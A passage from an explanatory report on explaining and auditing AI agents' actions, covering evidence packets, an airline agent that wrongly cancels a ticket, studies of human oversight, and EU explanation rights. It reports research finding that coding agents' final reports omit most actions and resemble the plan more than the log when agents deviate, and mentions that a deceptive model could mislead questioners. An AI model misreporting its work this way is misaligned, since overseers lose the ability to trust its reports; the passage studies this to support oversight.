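Raza and colleagues' principle is that anything that can influence later behaviour should be visible to the people who need to see it. A harness can store notes and tool calls directly, but people have to infer an agent's beliefs from its text or internal activity, and either can mislead. An explanation should therefore make clear which parts are records and which are interpretations.

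### The Minimal Explanation Packet

Chaduvula and colleagues, who ran experiments on job adverts and agent logs, also proposed the Minimal Explanation Packet, a format that combines an explanation with the evidence behind it and signs of its reliability. For the job classifier, the packet would contain the word scores, the advert with its label and the model's confidence, and a measure of how stable the scores are when the text changes. For an agent, the evidence includes the user's request, the tool calls and their results, and changes to the agent's memory or plan. The signs of reliability are log checks and replays.

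The table shows a completed packet for the airline run, using the invented details from earlier sections. The row for alternatives comes from a longer version of the packet in Raza and colleagues' survey.

| Field | Entry | Missing from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The agent noted that a basic economy fare allowed changes (step 3). It cancelled the ticket (step 6), and the system refused the exchange (step 7). | Why the model misread the fare |
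| Request | Move booking K7Q2MX from 12 to 19 May | How much the new date mattered to the customer |
| Observations | "Basic economy. No changes." (step 1), the policy (step 2) and the refusal (step 7) | Whether the booking record was correct |
| Tool calls | Six calls with their inputs and results | Changes that staff made to the booking by other means |
| Notes | "Fare allows changes. Find flights on 19 May." | Any doubt that the model didn't write down |
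| Consent | The agent's offer and the customer's reply (step 5) | What the customer understood |
| Alternatives | None recorded | Options the model considered without mentioning them |
| Log check | The note contradicts the booking record | Whether the contradiction caused the loss |
| Replay | 5 of 5 runs succeeded with a correct note, 1 of 5 with the original | The whole entry, which requires new runs in a test system |

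This packet would serve all four people. The passenger can point to the observations and the note, and the developer can use the replay. But explaining the misreading would still require further experiments on step 3.

Raza and colleagues' longer version also includes triggered safeguards, estimates of energy use, timestamps and digital signatures. In their design, software checks the packet before releasing a result, to confirm that nobody has altered the records, that the agent's actions agree closely enough with its plan, and that differences in how it treats groups of people stay within a limit. If a check fails, the software alerts a person and reverses the result.

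The airline run might well pass these checks, because nobody altered the log, the agent mostly did what it had planned, and one run provides no evidence about groups. Even if the run failed a check, the ticket would already be gone. For an agent, such checks have to come before each action that is hard to undo, and at least one should compare the agent's notes with the evidence.

### What goes missing from a summary of a long run?

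Chaduvula and colleagues' packet for an agent uses the trace as the explanation, with each piece of reasoning linked to the action that followed. A trace of eight steps fits on a page, but one with hundreds of steps needs a summary, which the agent often writes in its final message.

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much these messages leave out in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Sessions with any tool calls averaged about 65 calls. The final report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only broad types of action, such as reading or writing.

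Leaving out most actions isn't necessarily a fault, since few readers care about every file an agent opened. But the measure gives a routine search the same weight as the deletion of a database, so it doesn't show whether the reports left out the right things. Reports covered about as much in sessions that later needed human correction as in other sessions, so a developer can't rely on low coverage as a warning that a session will need correction.

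Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports resemble what the agent planned more than what it did. They turned the plan P, the log L and the report R into sequences of action types and calculated

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

where LCS is the length of the longest series of actions that appears in both sequences in the same order, and |R| is the length of the report's sequence. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one and never runs the tests, but reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported actions appear in the plan and only one appears in the log, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

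Overall, reports did not resemble the plan more than the log. But the further the agent's actions departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan, which suggests that reports are least dependable when the agent has not done what it planned. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions about how often reports were false, because their automated judge accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human reader of the same logs had rejected.

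Like a compressed history, a summary written for people can repeat an agent's mistake as fact. If each statement linked to the step that supports it, a reader could check a claim about the fare against the booking record.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, an interface that lets people start with an overview of a coding agent's work and then open individual actions. It displays the time, cost and number of model calls for each part, so parts where these are unusually high stand out. These figures would not have drawn attention to the airline agent's false note, which took one short call.

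For very long runs, Chaduvula and colleagues suggest checking the log in segments. This is practical, but if the booking record is in one segment and the false note in another, a judge that receives them separately can't find the contradiction. So each check would also need the important facts from earlier segments.

### Do people find more errors with an explanation?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies that tested this on complete runs, with 12 participants each. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots.

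In the first study, people and the agent worked together on three tasks. They got the cost of aquarium passes wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In a simpler task, ordering a pizza, the log listed three items as added to the cart when the agent had added only two, and the participant believed the log. A packet should therefore include evidence from outside the agent, such as the contents of the cart, as well as the agent's description of its actions.

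The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organized around the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster (by about 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). The study had 12 participants, so these estimates are rough, and a moderate gain in accuracy remains possible. An interface that saves time but makes people surer of their mistakes could do harm if the airline used it to approve cancellations.

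Explanations of single answers can have a similar effect. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. With the model's explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more an explanation convinced people that an answer was correct, the worse they were at detecting wrong answers.

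But explanations can help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested them on questions from the LSAT, an entrance exam for American law schools. People who saw a model's explanation answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answer. They also recovered from more of the model's errors (47.5% against 27.5%). One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an argument. The airline's customer could check an explanation this way only if it came with the booking record and the policy.

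### Can people just ask the model?

A reader who can ask questions isn't limited to a fixed summary. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a model should explain itself in conversation, work out what the user already knows and offer help without waiting for the right question. The airline's customer and its developer could then get different explanations of the same run.

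This is a proposal with hypothetical examples rather than an experiment. In one example, researchers question a model while altering its internal connections, so they can compare its account with the changes they made.

The main objection is that the results are hard to reproduce. The user's replies shape the explanation, so two auditors who ask different questions may receive different accounts. Kim and colleagues concede that this makes reproducibility and controlled comparisons "exceptionally difficult". They suggest using language models as stand-ins for users in some tests, and ending each conversation with a written report that people can share and correct. Two auditors might still end up with different reports. Kim and colleagues also consider other methods a better fit for safety-critical uses, because a deceptive model could mislead the person asking.

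Even an honest model's answers may be unfaithful, just as its written reasoning may be. If a developer asks why the model wrote the false note, it produces a new answer from the text in its context. The developer could ask several times, restoring the same context each time, and check every claim against the log. Conflicting answers would be a reason to distrust them, but a model can also give the same wrong answer each time.

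### What does European law require?

European Union law gives people certain rights to an explanation, but these mostly depend on a "decision" having been made. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent and decisions necessary for a contract. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in such decisions.

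The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) clarified this right in case C-203/22. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the automated decision. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* says the company must explain the procedure and principles but need not disclose the algorithm. The Court also suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, which would tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, a court or data protection authority can examine the information privately and decide what the person may see.

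The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists most of the relevant systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring but not airline customer service. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. For most high-risk systems, it specifies the logs' purpose but not their exact fields, so a developer could record every tool call without saving the full text the model received at each step.

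The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organization that uses the system. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and when no other EU law already provides it.

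| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 (explanation) | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 12 (logging), Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 12 (logging), AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The logging dates come from an amendment that the EU published on EUR-Lex in July 2026. The amendment postponed most of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including Article 12 and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it kept the general start date of 2 August 2026 given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

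The right in Article 86 may have little practical effect yet. Under the amended Article 111, the Act generally covers high-risk systems already in use before the postponed dates only if their design changes significantly after those dates. A literal reading would exclude, until at least December 2027, nearly every Annex III system now in use, though a court might read Articles 86 and 111 differently. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

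### Which step is the decision?

An agent makes many choices in a run, and the law doesn't specify which of them is the decision. In the airline run, an explanation of the cancellation alone would leave out the error at step 3, even though the cancellation is the most obvious candidate because it is how the customer lost the ticket.

Suppose a bank's agent processing a loan application reads a payslip for £45,000, records an income of £30,000 and refuses the loan several steps later. If the bank explains only that the income was too low, the applicant can't tell what went wrong. If the bank adds that it used a figure of £30,000 and would have approved the loan at £45,000, the applicant can spot the error. A counterfactual explanation of the last step can therefore be enough to contest a decision, even if it doesn't show where the error began. This works because the applicant knows the correct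 income. If the agent had misread something that only the bank could check, the applicant would need an explanation of the earlier steps as well.

An earlier step can sometimes count as a decision. In case C-634/21 (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An agent's note can influence later steps just as strongly, but it is unclear whether a court would also treat it as a decision. The applicant may not need that argument, since the refusal already gives a right to an explanation of the procedure, which included the note.

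If a bank employee reviews the agent's recommendation and makes the final decision, Article 22 may no longer apply, because the decision is not solely automated. Article 86 can still apply, because it covers decisions that a deployer makes based on a system's output. But the employee may have read only a short summary that gave the income as £30,000. To explain the decision, the bank would need to keep that summary as well as the agent's log.
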